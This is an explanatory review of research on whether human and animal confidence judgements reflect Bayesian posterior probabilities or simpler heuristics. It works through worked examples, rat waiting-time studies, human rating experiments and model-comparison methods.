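# Can the brain's confidence judgements approximate Bayesian inference without using Bayes' rule?

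## What it means for confidence to be Bayesian

Confidence is an observer's graded sense that a decision just made is correct. Psychologists have asked people to rate it since the late nineteenth century. Neuroscientists now also study it in monkeys and rodents, inferring it from their behaviour. An animal that is unsure of a decision may turn down a hard choice in favour of a small, sure reward, or give up early on a reward it has to wait for. People can use confidence to decide when to stop gathering information, how much to learn from an outcome, and whose opinion should count for more in a group.

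The leading theory of confidence holds that the brain computes a posterior probability, which is the probability of a hypothesis after Bayes' rule has combined prior knowledge with the present evidence. Confidence is then the posterior probability that the choice was right. The rival view is that confidence comes from a heuristic, a rule that turns the evidence into a confidence value without computing a posterior probability. The simplest heuristic bases confidence only on the strength of the sensory signal. Because strong signals usually go with correct decisions, the output of this rule behaves much like a probability, and in many experiments it behaves exactly like one.

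### The standard task

In most of the experiments, a stimulus appears for a fraction of a second, and the observer assigns it to one of two categories (such as tilted left or tilted right) and then rates their confidence on a scale with a few steps. Because the nervous system is noisy, the same stimulus makes a different impression from trial to trial. Models represent the impression on one trial as an internal measurement, x. Across trials, x follows a Gaussian distribution centred on the true stimulus. The spread of that distribution, σ, is the sensory uncertainty, which experimenters can raise by, for example, lowering the image's contrast. Experimenters know the true stimulus but cannot observe x, which is the observer's only information about the stimulus on that trial.

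In the simplest version, the stimulus is +1 in one category and −1 in the other, and the two categories occur equally often. In real experiments, the stimulus often varies within each category, but two fixed values are enough to show the problem.

Bayes' rule, as Griffiths (2024) puts it in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, indicates how rational agents should update their beliefs about hypotheses in light of data. Here the hypotheses are the two categories and the datum is x:

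p(+1 | x) = p(x | +1) p(+1) / [ p(x | +1) p(+1) + p(x | −1) p(−1) ]

The prior, p(+1), is the probability of category +1 before the stimulus appears. The likelihood, p(x | +1), is the probability of getting measurement x if the category is +1. For a Gaussian, the likelihood is proportional to exp(−(x − 1)²/2σ²) under category +1 and to exp(−(x + 1)²/2σ²) under category −1.

It is easier to work with the ratio of the two posteriors. The denominator cancels, the equal priors cancel, and the logarithm of what remains is

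log odds = [ (x + 1)² − (x − 1)² ] / 2σ² = 2x/σ²

Log odds of zero mean that both categories are equally likely. The sign of the log odds gives the choice, +1 if positive and −1 if negative. Their size gives the confidence, which is the posterior probability that the choice is correct and equals 1/(1 + exp(−2|x|/σ²)). The values for three measurements and two noise levels are as follows.

| Measurement x | Log odds, σ = 1 | Posterior, σ = 1 | Log odds, σ = 2 | Posterior, σ = 2 |
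|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

### Quantities that rise together

Suppose the ratings are low, medium and high, and σ is always 1. When choosing +1, one observer gives a confidence rating based directly on the measurement, which is low below 0.75, high above 1.25 and medium in between. These cut-offs are called criteria. Another observer computes the posterior and sets the criteria at 0.82 and 0.92, the posteriors for measurements of 0.75 and 1.25. The two observers therefore give the same rating on every trial, so no number of trials could distinguish them.

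At σ = 2, the two observers give different ratings if each keeps the same criteria. The observer who reads the measurement still rates confidence as low, medium and high for measurements of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The observer who computes the posterior rates it as low for all three, because none gives a posterior above 0.68. This observer now needs a measurement above 3 for a medium rating and above 5 for a high one. Doubling the noise quadruples the measurement x needed for each of these ratings, because the log odds have σ² in the denominator.

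The experimenter cannot see these measurements but can count ratings, and the two observers' counts differ sharply when σ is 2. When the stimulus is +1 and σ is 1, x exceeds 1.25 on about 40% of trials, so both observers report +1 with high confidence that often. When σ is 2, the observer who reads the measurement does so on 45% of trials and the observer who computes the posterior on 2%. The fixed criterion also makes confident mistakes more common as σ increases. When the stimulus is −1, x exceeds 1.25 on about 1% of trials at σ = 1 and on 13% at σ = 2.

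In *Doubly Bayesian Analysis of Confidence in Perceptual Decision-Making*, Aitchison, Bang and colleagues (2015) imagine a subject who reports high confidence whenever some heuristic quantity exceeds 0.3. If the posterior exceeds 0.4 in exactly those cases, a criterion of 0.4 on the posterior describes the reports equally well. Two internal quantities are functionally equivalent in a task if they produce the same responses in every condition. When the criteria can take any value, any two quantities that always rise together are equivalent in this sense, because the criteria can be adjusted to give the same reports.

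Confidence ratings can distinguish an account based on raw strength from one based on the posterior only if the two rank some measurements differently. For example, a measurement of 1.5 at σ = 2 deserves more confidence than a measurement of 1 at σ = 1 by raw strength, but less by posterior (0.68 against 0.88). No placement of criteria can make both rankings yield the same ratings. Experiments therefore need evidence with at least two dimensions to separate the accounts. Aitchison and colleagues modelled two sensory signals per trial, one from each of two viewing intervals. Adler and Ma (2018), in *Comparing Bayesian and non-Bayesian accounts of human confidence reports*, varied both the orientation of a stimulus and how reliably people could see it.

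The criteria must stay fixed across conditions, or change only in a way the theory constrains, because a model with its own free criteria for every level of σ can always match the Bayesian observer in this task. Adler and Ma therefore gave each of their models one set of criterion parameters for all reliability levels. Even then, varying σ does not rule out every heuristic. An observer who divided the measurement by σ², with no notion of probability, would match the Bayesian observer in every condition here, and other rules can come close. Ratings in this task cannot settle whether such a rule amounts to inference.

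The same ambiguity affects recordings from the brain. Several groups have found neural activity that varies with behavioural signs of confidence, in areas including the monkey's parietal cortex and the rat's orbitofrontal cortex. Adler and Ma point out that most of these studies used stimuli that vary along one dimension, such as the ratio of two odours in a mixture. In such a study, a neuron that tracks the measurement and one that tracks the probability of being correct would look alike.

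### Three claims under one name

"Confidence is Bayesian" can mean at least three things, and an experiment that supports one of them may have no bearing on another.

The weakest claim is that confidence rises with the posterior probability of being correct. Higher ratings on the kinds of trial where people are more often right would support this claim, and ratings unrelated to accuracy would count against it. But in the example with σ fixed at 1, the raw measurement passes this test just as well as the posterior. A correlation between confidence and accuracy therefore shows that confidence is informative, but provides very little evidence about how it is computed.

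A more demanding claim is that confidence takes account of sensory uncertainty from trial to trial. Experimenters can test this by mixing levels of σ unpredictably and checking whether the same measurement gets a lower confidence rating when σ is larger. If σ stayed the same over many trials, observers could adjust their criteria by experience without any sense of how noisy the current trial is. People do seem to have some access to their own uncertainty. In *Evaluation of Objective Uncertainty in the Visual System* (2009), Barthelmé and Mamassian had observers choose between pairs of noisy stimuli in a task where picking the less uncertain one improved performance. The choices showed that observers had a reliable measure of visual uncertainty. But confidence ratings might not draw on the same information as these choices. Observers could also know σ without using it the way Bayes' rule requires.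 Adler and Ma tested models, which they call "probabilistic non-Bayesian", in which the observer knows and uses σ but never computes a posterior over the categories.

The strongest claim, about mechanism, is that the brain represents a prior and a likelihood and combines them by Bayes' rule. Good performance in a single task cannot establish this because, as Koblinger, Fiser and Lengyel (2021) explain in *Representations of uncertainty*, the best action is a function of the observations. A system could compute that function directly and respond optimally without representing a posterior.

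We can test the mechanism by changing one ingredient, keeping the rest the same, and seeing how behaviour changes. Suppose category +1 becomes three times as common as category −1. Bayes' rule then adds log 3, about 1.1, to the log odds on every trial, whatever the noise. A measurement of 1 goes from a posterior of 0.88 to 0.96 when σ is 1, and from 0.62 to 0.83 when σ is 2, so the prior matters more when the evidence is poor. An observer who combines a prior with a likelihood should show this pattern in their confidence ratings as soon as they know the new prior, without having to learn a new response for each measurement. A conference abstract by Gunniya Prakash, Moon and Goris (2026) is titled *Perceptual confidence seems blind to prior information*. If that is right, it counts against the claim that the brain combines a prior with a likelihood, at least for confidence ratings, though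 confidence could still respond to σ.

Changing the payoffs offers a similar test. Koblinger and colleagues note that a system with a posterior can apply the new rewards without changing its perceptual processing, whereas a system that maps observations directly onto actions has to relearn the task. They find widespread evidence that the brain represents uncertainty about the variable a decision depends on. They judge the behavioural evidence insufficient for the much broader idea of a "fully Bayesian" brain, which represents uncertainty about many variables all along the perceptual pathway, including those the current task does not need.

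### The two hypotheses

The Bayesian confidence hypothesis is that confidence depends only on the posterior probability that the chosen option is correct. In Adler and Ma's precise version, the measurement affects the confidence report only through the log odds. This is stricter than saying that confidence varies with the posterior, because two trials with the same posterior must get the same rating (apart from noise in the rating itself) even if one stimulus was faint and the other vivid. However, the criteria that separate one rating from the next may lie anywhere, so someone who calls a 70% chance "very high confidence" can still satisfy the hypothesis.

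In *Confidence as Bayesian Probability*, Meyniel, Sigman and Mainen (2015) formally define subjective confidence as Bayesian probability. They distinguish distributional confidence, which is implicit in a population of neurons that encodes a whole probability distribution, from summary confidence, a single number that the brain reads out from that distribution and can use for a rating or a bet. For a choice between two tilts, the summary can be the larger posterior probability or the absolute value of the log odds. They treat these as equivalent algorithms, which fits with the arithmetic above. For an estimate of a continuous quantity, such as an exact angle, their summary is the precision of the distribution, the inverse of its variance. They acknowledged that theories in which neurons encode full probability distributions had not yet been empirically validated, and that the brain might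 instead represent a mean and a variance separately.

In a narrower usage, "confidence" means the probability that a particular choice is correct given the evidence, and "certainty" refers to every other probability distribution in the brain. For example, a driver's brain may hold a distribution over the car's heading, which is a form of certainty. The term "confidence" applies only once the driver commits, even silently, to veering left or right. Confidence is the driver's own estimate of the probability, which can differ from what an ideal observer with full knowledge of the situation would compute. It can therefore be miscalibrated, since the estimate may come from a wrong model of the world.

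Defining confidence as a posterior probability makes the claim impossible to refute, and Adler and Ma object to settling the question that way. People with no training can give a meaningful answer when asked how confident they are, so the word already means something to them, and whether it means a posterior probability is an empirical question. Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev (2024), in *Challenging the Bayesian confidence hypothesis in perceptual decision-making*, divide the hypothesis into three assumptions: people know the statistical structure of the task, they estimate the probability of being correct, and they do the computation correctly. A failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is wrong, but not which one. For example, someone who believes that σ is 1 when it is really 2 could follow Bayes' rule and still give the same ratings as the observer who reads the measurement.

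Xue and colleagues contrast this with the raw-evidence hypothesis, which holds that confidence is read directly from the strength of the sensory evidence, with no probability computed. In their example, an observer judges whether dots are moving left or right. One group of neurons responds to leftward motion and another to rightward motion, and the difference in their activity is the evidence. Under the raw-evidence hypothesis, the criteria are applied directly to that difference. A Bayesian observer must also know how the activity of both groups is distributed under each direction of motion, to convert the difference into likelihoods and then into a probability.

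Xue and colleagues concede that it is hard to say what "raw" evidence is or where in the brain to find it, and the choice of scale affects how confidence changes with difficulty. In the worked example, the categories stay at +1 and −1 while the noise grows. Xue and colleagues instead keep the noise at 1 and move the two distributions further apart for easier stimuli. On their scale, a fixed criterion at an evidence value of 1 corresponds to odds of 1.6 to 1 in a hard condition, 2.7 to 1 in a medium one and 7.4 to 1 in an easy one. If the worked example is redrawn on that scale, with the separation halved and the criterion left at 1.25, high-confidence reports of +1 fall from 40% to 23% when the task gets harder, whereas on the original scale they rose to 45%. So an observer with fixed criteria and no knowledge of σ can still become less confident on harder trials, though the drop is smaller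 than the Bayesian one, which goes to 2% on either scale. A fall in confidence with difficulty is therefore weak evidence that observers take uncertainty into account, unless the experiment also establishes the scale of the evidence.

Besides the two hypotheses, *Using artificial neural networks to reveal the human confidence computation* (2025) lists other rules that start from posterior probabilities, including the entropy of the whole distribution (a measure of how spread out it is) and the gap between the two most probable options. With only two options, all these rules depend on a single number, so their confidence values rise and fall together, and free criteria make the rules functionally equivalent. They can differ once there is a third option.

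### How researchers fit and compare models

To test these ideas on data, researchers turn each into a model that assigns a probability to every possible response on every trial. They can't observe x, so the model uses its distribution. The probability of a "high" rating is the probability that x falls in the region where the rule gives that rating. The 40% and 2% above are predictions of this kind. Each model has free parameters, typically the noise at each level of difficulty and the positions of the criteria. Many also have a lapse rate, for trials on which the observer responds at random, and some extra noise in the confidence rating itself. Researchers fit the model by finding the parameter values that make the observed responses most probable or, as Adler and Ma did, by sampling from the range of values that are plausible given the data.

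A model with more parameters can fit better just by fitting noise in the data, so researchers rank models by a score that accounts for flexibility. One common score, AIC, is twice the number of free parameters minus twice the log likelihood of the data at the best fit, and lower is better. Cross-validation addresses the same problem by testing how well a model predicts trials that weren't used to fit it. Aitchison and colleagues used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each model given the data. The choice of score matters less when rival models have the same number of parameters, as in each matched pair in the study by Xue and colleagues, because the penalty for flexibility is then the same for both.

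Such scores only rank the models being compared. The best of them may still miss obvious features of the data, so careful studies also plot its predictions against the ratings. Many also run a recovery test, in which they simulate data from each model and check that the fitting procedure identifies the model that produced them. Models that are functionally equivalent in a task will fail this test however many trials are simulated. *Probability versus Evidence* (Xue, Shekhar and Rahnev, 2026) attributes much of the field's difficulty to its reliance on simple two-choice tasks, which often constrain the models too weakly to distinguish those that compute probabilities from those that do not.

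## Waiting rats and rating humans: the patterns expected of Bayesian confidence

Much of the early evidence that confidence is Bayesian came from two-choice tasks of this kind. Researchers worked out how a Bayesian observer's confidence should change with difficulty, both on correct choices and on errors, then looked for that pattern in rats and people.

### Rats waiting for water

In the rat experiments, the animal puts its snout into a port, smells a mixture of two odours and goes to another port on the left or right, depending on which odour is stronger. A correct choice earns a drop of water. The closer the mixture is to half and half, the harder the choice. Medical Xpress (2008), reporting on an early study, compared the task to judging whether a blend of blue and green is more blue or more green. The team recorded single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, an area at the front of the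 brain that rats and humans share. Some of these neurons fired much more strongly for difficult mixtures than for easy ones. Zachary Mainen, one of the researchers, said that after the rat had decided, their firing seemed to reflect how uncertain it was of getting its reward.

The group also looked for confidence in behaviour. *Behavioural Correlate of Choice Confidence in a Discrete Trial Paradigm* describes a version of the task in which Kepecs and colleagues delayed the reward and gave the rats a short time to continue the trial or abandon it and start again. The rats were more willing to wait when a model of the task predicted higher confidence, but each trial showed only whether a rat waited or gave up.

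Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, replaced this with a graded measure, the number of seconds a rat would wait for water. Ten rats smelled mixtures of two forms of the chemical 2-octanol, in proportions from 50:50 to 80:20. After a correct choice, the water arrived after a random delay of 0.5 to 8 seconds. After an error it never came, and the rat got no signal that it had been wrong, so it waited until it gave up. The researchers also withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials, to see how long a rat would wait when it was right. Each error trial and each of these catch trials therefore gave both a choice and a waiting time. In tasks where the animal can opt out for a small, sure reward, each trial gives either a choice or an opt-out, and the animal may opt out just because its attention has drifted.

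Lak and colleagues also derived how long an ideal rat would wait. Let C be the rat's confidence that it chose correctly. As time passes without water, it becomes more likely that the choice was wrong, so the rate at which the rat can expect reward falls. It should leave when that rate drops below κ, the rate it could earn by starting new trials. If the delays follow an exponential distribution with time constant τ, Bayes' rule gives

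optimal waiting time = τ [ log( C / (1 − C) ) + log( (1 − κτ) / κτ ) ]

The first logarithm is the log odds that the choice was correct, so waiting time should increase linearly with the log odds. In the experiment, τ was 1.5 seconds. A rat that could otherwise earn one reward every 15 seconds should wait about 3.3 seconds at a confidence of 0.5, 4.9 seconds at 0.75 and 7.7 seconds at 0.95.

The researchers estimated each rat's noise from its choices, then fitted κ to its overall distribution of waiting times, allowing for an animal's sense of elapsed time becoming less precise as time passes. With those values fixed, the model matched how waiting varied with difficulty and outcome. Accuracy rose with waiting time from chance to near perfect. On mixtures of intermediate difficulty, all ten rats were more accurate on trials where they waited a long time than on trials where they gave up early.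 As the mixtures got easier, waiting times rose after correct choices and fell after errors. When plotted against difficulty, the two lines spread apart from a common point, hence the name "folded-X pattern".

To test whether this behaviour depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, Lak and colleagues injected the area with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons. The injection tubes were in the right place in four of the nine rats that had surgery. In those four, the drug did not change the accuracy of the choices, and the average waiting time stayed about the same. But waiting times depended much less on difficulty and outcome, because the rats gave up sooner after correct choices and waited longer after errors. In three rats whose tubes missed the target area, the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting.

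This is good evidence that choosing and acting on confidence rely on partly different brain areas, although the sample is small. It has no bearing on whether the lost signal was a probability, because silencing a signal of evidence strength could have had the same effect. Lak and colleagues argue that only models that take the probability of being correct into account can explain the waiting times. In their own model, however, that probability depends on a single varying quantity, the distance of the measurement x from the 50:50 boundary:

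C = Φ(|x| / σ)

Here x is zero at the boundary, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the proportion of a bell curve that lies below a given value. As long as σ stays the same, a rat that had learned to wait longer after larger distances could produce the same waiting times without computing C.

Costa's doctoral thesis, *Neural and behavioral correlates of decision confidence* (2014), includes the same experiments and two further findings. Soon after the choice, the firing of some neurons in both the orbitofrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, a deeper region that helps evaluate outcomes, varied with confidence and with waiting time. In another experiment, one side gave more water than the other for a block of trials. The rats favoured that side and were more accurate when they chose against it, but they waited equally long on both. At a given confidence, a larger reward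 justifies a longer wait, while the lower accuracy on the side with more water justifies a shorter one. Equal waits could mean that these two effects cancelled out, or that reward size did not affect how long the rats waited. Costa explained the results with a model in which a confidence estimate biased by reward interacts with an unbiased one.

In *Behavior- and Modality-General Representation of Confidence in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Masset, Ott and colleagues set a stricter standard for calling a neural signal confidence. The signal should appear whatever the source of the information and should guide more than one kind of behaviour. A neuron that responds only to odours would fail this standard, but one that tracks distance from the boundary on a scale common to several senses could still pass.

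### People rating clicks and countries

Sanders, Hangya and Kepecs (2016), in *Signatures of a statistical computation in the human sense of confidence*, looked for the same patterns in people. Five volunteers heard a stream of clicks in each ear and had three seconds to press a button for the faster stream. The rates ranged from 50 clicks per second in both ears, which gave no basis for a choice, to 65 in one and 35 in the other. The clicks stopped when the volunteer responded. The volunteer then rated their confidence from 1 (a random guess) to 5 and learned whether the choice was correct.

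The five completed 22,427 trials in total, and each person showed all the predicted patterns. Accuracy rose with confidence, even among trials of equal difficulty. As the difference in click rates grew, confidence rose on correct trials and fell on errors. When the clicks favoured neither side, the average rating was about 3, the middle of the scale. The same patterns appeared in a second task, in which 27 people with no training or feedback judged which of two countries had the larger population. In that task, the ratio of the populations replaced the difference in click rates.

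Sanders and colleagues then simulated a Bayesian observer for each person. They estimated σ from the person's choices and computed the probability of being correct for each simulated measurement. They divided these probabilities into five bands so that the simulated observer used each rating as often as the person did. The simulated ratings followed the real ones closely, even though there were no parameters left to adjust. For the clicks, the fit improved when the researchers mixed the computed confidence with a random value. The best weight on the computed confidence ranged from 0.49 to 0.72 and averaged 0.57, where 1 would mean a noiseless report and 0 a random one.

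They concluded that the human feeling of confidence comes from a mental computation of statistical confidence, and that no error-prone heuristic is needed to explain it. They examined the heuristic that people base confidence on how long a decision took. Slower decisions did get lower ratings. But on errors, reaction times changed with difficulty differently across people, while ratings always fell as the evidence got stronger, so speed could not fully account for the ratings. A rule based on distance from the boundary is much harder to exclude.

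### How distance alone produces the pattern

Suppose the stimulus lies a distance s from the boundary, and the observer's measurement x varies around s with a standard deviation of 1. The observer chooses by the sign of x. When s is 2, x usually falls well on the correct side. An error happens when noise carries x past zero, and because noise that large is rare, x usually ends up only just past it. When s is 0, x is pure noise, so the measurements behind right and wrong choices are, on average, equally far from zero.

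| Stimulus s | Choices correct | Mean distance, correct | Mean distance, errors | Mean posterior, correct | Mean posterior, errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 84% | 1.29 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 98% | 2.06 | 0.37 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The two distance columns already have the folded-X pattern, so an observer who reports the distance will produce it without a prior, a likelihood or any knowledge of σ. The posteriors in the last two columns assume that the stimuli are spread evenly over a wide range on both sides of the boundary. The posterior is then Φ(|x|), as in the rat model, and it has the same pattern because it always rises with distance.

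The average of 0.75 for neutral stimuli also follows from this formula. Φ converts a measurement into its percentile in the noise distribution. When the stimulus is neutral, the measurement is pure noise, so every percentile is equally likely. Confidence is the larger of the percentile and one minus the percentile, so it is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1 and averages 0.75.

This looks like overconfidence, since choices about neutral stimuli are right only half the time. At s = 2 the observer looks underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.93 and an accuracy of 98%. Psychologists call this combination the hard-easy effect. Sanders and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated observer can show it, although some have taken it as a sign that people misjudge their own accuracy. The observer sees only x and cannot tell a neutral stimulus from a weak one. Across the trials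 on which its confidence is 0.75, it is right three times out of four. The mismatch appears only when an experimenter sorts the trials by the true value of s.

The posterior and the distance rise together, so we cannot use the fit to the ratings to distinguish the Bayesian observer from the distance rule. A simulated observer whose five bands were set on distance instead of the posterior would have given exactly the same ratings, at least before the researchers added the random value, and would also have averaged about 3 on neutral trials. Sanders and colleagues describe human confidence and statistical confidence as functionally equivalent, but in these tasks distance from the boundary is functionally equivalent to both.

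### Bayesian observers without the folded X

A Bayesian observer can also fail to show these patterns. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2019), in *The folded X-pattern is not necessarily a statistical signature of decision confidence*, set out the assumptions behind them. The average of 0.75 requires that the stimuli evenly cover a range from chance to near-perfect accuracy, that the noise is symmetric with a single peak at the true stimulus, and that the choice follows from the measurement without added randomness. In a separate 2018 paper, Adler and Ma had shown that the range of stimuli must be wide compared with the noise.

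Many experiments break the first of these conditions by using only a few levels of difficulty. Rausch and Zehetleitner simulated the extreme case, in which half the stimuli are neutral and the rest all lie at the same distance from the boundary. With a distance of 1, Bayes' rule gives an average confidence of about 0.64 on neutral trials. With a distance of 10, the average is 0.5, because a measurement near zero then means that the stimulus was neutral and the choice was a guess.

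The fall in confidence on errors also depends on the stimulus fully determining the right answer. Adler and Ma showed that confidence on errors need not fall if the stimulus makes an answer only probable. For example, dark clouds usually mean rain, but someone who sees them clearly and confidently predicts rain will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 10% of stimuli, whatever their strength, belong to the category on the other side of the boundary. Most errors at s = 2 then happen because the stimulus was an exception, not because the observer misperceived it. Average Bayesian confidence on errors rises from 0.70 at s = 0 to 0.81 at s = 2, whereas without the exceptions it falls from 0.75 to 0.63. So the folded X and the 0.75 average are not necessary for Bayesian confidence, and the distance rule shows that they are not sufficient for it.

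Rausch and Zehetleitner added a case that covers many ordinary experiments. In what they call the standard model, the observer has no information about how hard a particular trial is, although in practice people often have some. Their example is a driver in heavy rain who has to tell whether a traffic light is red or green. The driver has an impression of the colour, but can also see that the rain is blurring the view. In their general model, the observer gets one measurement of the category and another of how discriminable the stimulus is, and Bayes' rule uses both.

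Suppose that the observer knows the discriminability exactly, so the stimulus must be at either +s or −s. The log odds for the chosen side are then 2s|x|, so multiplying the mean distances in the table by 2s gives the mean log odds. On correct trials they are 0, 2.58 and 8.22 for s = 0, 1 and 2. On errors they are 0, 1.05 and 1.49. The mean distance on errors still shrinks as the task gets easier, but each unit of distance now adds more to the log odds, which more than makes up for the shrinkage. Confidence therefore rises on both correct trials and errors, which Rausch and Zehetleitner call the double-increase pattern.

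Simulated experiments of four million trials each confirmed this. When information about discriminability was precise, the Bayesian observer's confidence rose with discriminability on both correct and error trials. As the information got noisier, the slope on errors flattened and then turned negative, until the pattern matched the standard model. Taking discriminability into account made confidence a better predictor of accuracy when the information was good, and never made it a worse one. In tasks like these, rising confidence on errors may therefore come from an observer who uses all the available evidence, although some researchers had treated it as a sign of a heuristic.

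The human data that Rausch and Zehetleitner reviewed were mixed. The click and country tasks and one visual task produced the folded X. Six other studies did not, and three of those found the double increase. Those three varied difficulty through a separate feature of the stimulus, such as the proportion of dots moving together when people judged the direction of motion. In the click and country tasks, difficulty came from the quantity people were judging, so they had no independent sign of how hard a trial was. But the studies also differed in other ways, including whether people gave their choice and confidence at the same time.

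### Tilt and contrast in the same experiment

Xue, Fung and Rahnev (2026), in *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern*, varied both kinds of difficulty on the same trials. They recruited 78 people and analysed 72, after excluding six whose accuracy was near chance. In the first experiment, 55 people judged whether a striped patch was tilted clockwise or anticlockwise from a 45-degree line, and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. The tilt was half, equal to or twice each person's threshold, which averaged 2.26 degrees. The patch's contrast was low, medium or high. In the second experiment, 17 people made the same judgement about the direction of moving dots, and the researchers varied the motion's coherence instead of the contrast.

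The table gives the average slope of confidence as each feature made the task easier.

| What changed | Slope, correct trials | Slope, errors |
|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the patch | 0.14 | −0.05 |
| Direction of the dots | 0.09 | −0.05 |
| Contrast of the patch | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Coherence of the dots | 0.29 | 0.16 |

Moving the stimulus away from the boundary produced the folded X, and making the stimulus clearer produced the double increase. The results on errors are firm for the patches. In the smaller experiment with dots, they show the same trends but fall just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057 for direction and 0.077 for coherence).

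Both patterns came from the same trials, sorted once by tilt and once by contrast. This counts against the idea that the folded X appears only because people keep processing evidence after choosing and notice their mistakes, since that would affect both ways of sorting equally. Reaction times do not explain the results either, because when people misjudged the patches, they were slower but more confident at high contrast than at low contrast.

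Contrast also affected confidence more than its effect on performance warranted. In the first experiment, going from the smallest to the largest tilt raised d′, a standard measure of sensitivity, by 1.23 and confidence by 0.23 points. Going from the lowest to the highest contrast raised d′ by only 0.65 but confidence by 0.49 points. People were more confident about clear patches with a small tilt than about faint patches with a large one, although they were worse at judging the clear ones. A Bayesian observer could make the same mistake if it could see the contrast but had to infer the tilt from a noisy measurement. It would treat a clear patch as likely to be easy, and so would be overconfident on clear patches with a small tilt.

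Xue, Fung and Rahnev also trained 30 small artificial neural networks on the patch task. The sign of a single output unit's activation gave the network's choice, and its size gave the confidence. As in people, contrast raised the networks' confidence more than tilt did, and tilt raised their accuracy more. But the networks showed the folded X for both, with confidence on errors falling as tilt increased in all 30 networks and as contrast increased in 29. The researchers infer that the human double increase does not come from the task's statistics alone, and that it reflects some further process by which people monitor their decisions.

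The networks give only limited support for that inference, because the Bayesian prediction for contrast depends on which tilts the observer expects. If the tilts evenly cover a wide range, the posterior is Φ(|x|/σ) even for an observer who knows σ on every trial, and confidence on errors falls as contrast improves. If there are only a few tilts, all close to threshold, confidence on errors can rise instead. For tilts of 0.5, 1 and 2 units, which have the same proportions as those in the human experiment, the mean log odds on errors rise from about 0.69 when σ is 2 to about 0.99 when σ is 1.

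The networks learned from random tilts between 0.05 and 2 degrees, and the test used tilts of about 0.2 degrees or less. That is close to the wide-range case, so a Bayesian observer with the same training might well have shown the folded X for contrast too. An observer that had learned the three tilts in the human experiment and could see the contrast should have shown the double increase. The difference between people and networks could therefore come from what each had learned to expect.

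The human results don't rule out the Bayesian confidence hypothesis, but they are a problem for the distance rule. If higher contrast strengthens the signal or reduces the noise, measurements on errors should fall closer to the boundary, so someone who based confidence on distance alone should have been less confident about high-contrast errors. The distance rule could still explain the results if higher contrast amplified the noise along with the signal.

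The weighted evidence and visibility model, a slightly more complex heuristic, fits the data better. It treats confidence as a mixture of the evidence for the choice and how clearly the observer can see the stimulus. Clear stimuli therefore get higher ratings even on errors, and the model doesn't require a posterior. Xue, Fung and Rahnev point to an earlier study by Shekhar and Rahnev that fits this account. Shekhar and Rahnev varied the contrast of patches but embedded them in visual noise so that the image as a whole always had the same contrast, which made clarity hard to judge at a glance, and they found the folded X. But when Xue, Fung and Rahnev reanalysed data from people who had explicit information about difficulty, the folded X disappeared and no clear double increase replaced it.

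Hiding the contrast would also affect a Bayesian observer who could otherwise see it, so Shekhar and Rahnev's result does not favour the heuristic. Under both accounts, confidence on errors can rise as the stimulus gets clearer. They differ in how much it should rise at each combination of tilt and contrast, and testing this difference means fitting whole models to the ratings.

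## Judging tilted gratings: simple rules that come close to the Bayesian answer

Adler and Ma fitted models to people's choices and ratings because they doubted that patterns such as the folded X could identify the computation behind confidence. Eleven people took part in their main experiment. On each trial, the computer picked one of two categories at random, drew a tilt from that category's bell-shaped distribution and showed a stimulus with that tilt for 50 milliseconds.

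Every participant did two tasks. In Task A, the categories had mean tilts of −4 and 4 degrees from horizontal, each with a standard deviation of 5 degrees. In Task B, both categories had a mean of 0, but the standard deviation was 3 degrees for category 1 and 12 degrees for category 2. So a nearly horizontal stimulus probably came from category 1, and one tilted steeply in either direction probably came from category 2. The categories overlap so much that even an ideal observer would be right only about 80% of the time.

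Six of the people saw drifting striped patches (gratings), which the researchers made less reliable by lowering the contrast. The other five saw ellipses, whose tilt is harder to see the rounder they are. Each kind of stimulus had six levels of reliability, shown in random order. After each stimulus, people pressed one of eight buttons to report both the category they chose and their confidence, from "very low" to "very high".

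People learned the categories over 2,880 training trials, with feedback after every answer and stimuli clearer than any in the test. On the 4,320 test trials, they got only a percentage score at the end of each block. Feedback on each test answer might have let them learn how often they were right at each combination of tilt and clarity, and rate their confidence from memory. The researchers also didn't tell people what probability each button stood for, since that would have trained them to use a particular model of confidence.

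### The Bayesian answer in each task

The observer has to allow for every tilt that could have produced the measurement x. With bell-shaped distributions, this comes down to adding variances. In Task A, x has a variance of σ² + 25 in both categories, where 25 is the square of the 5-degree spread. The log odds in favour of category 2 are

log odds (Task A) = 8x / (σ² + 25)

In the earlier example with two fixed stimuli, the log odds were 2x/σ², so an observer without noise was certain. Here some doubt always remains, because both categories can produce the same tilt. An observer who sees a tilt of 4 degrees without noise should give category 2 a probability of only 0.78.

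As before, varying the reliability of the measurement distinguishes the Bayesian observer from one who goes by tilt alone. A measurement of 8 degrees with σ = 10 gives a posterior of 0.63, lower than the 0.78 for a noiseless measurement of 4 degrees. So only the observer who goes by tilt should be more confident about the 8 degrees.

In Task B, x has a variance of σ² + 9 in category 1 and σ² + 144 in category 2. The log odds in favour of category 1 are

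log odds (Task B) = ½ log[ (σ² + 144) / (σ² + 9) ] − 135x² / [ 2(σ² + 9)(σ² + 144) ]

Here the noise affects the choice as well as the confidence. Suppose x is 7 degrees. With no noise, the Bayesian observer chooses category 2 and is 76% confident. With noise of σ = 5, the same measurement could easily have come from a smaller tilt, so the observer chooses category 1 with 56% confidence.

Lee, Denison and Ma (2023), in *Challenging the fixed-criterion model of perceptual decision-making*, explain why a task like this can show whether people move their boundary as noise increases, while ordinary two-choice tasks often cannot. From the answers in an ordinary task, researchers can work out how well someone separates the two stimuli and how far their boundary is from the neutral point, both in units of the noise. But these two numbers depend on the strength of the internal signal, the noise and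 the position of the boundary, which are all unknown. Many combinations of the three fit the same answers, some with a fixed boundary and some with a moving one.

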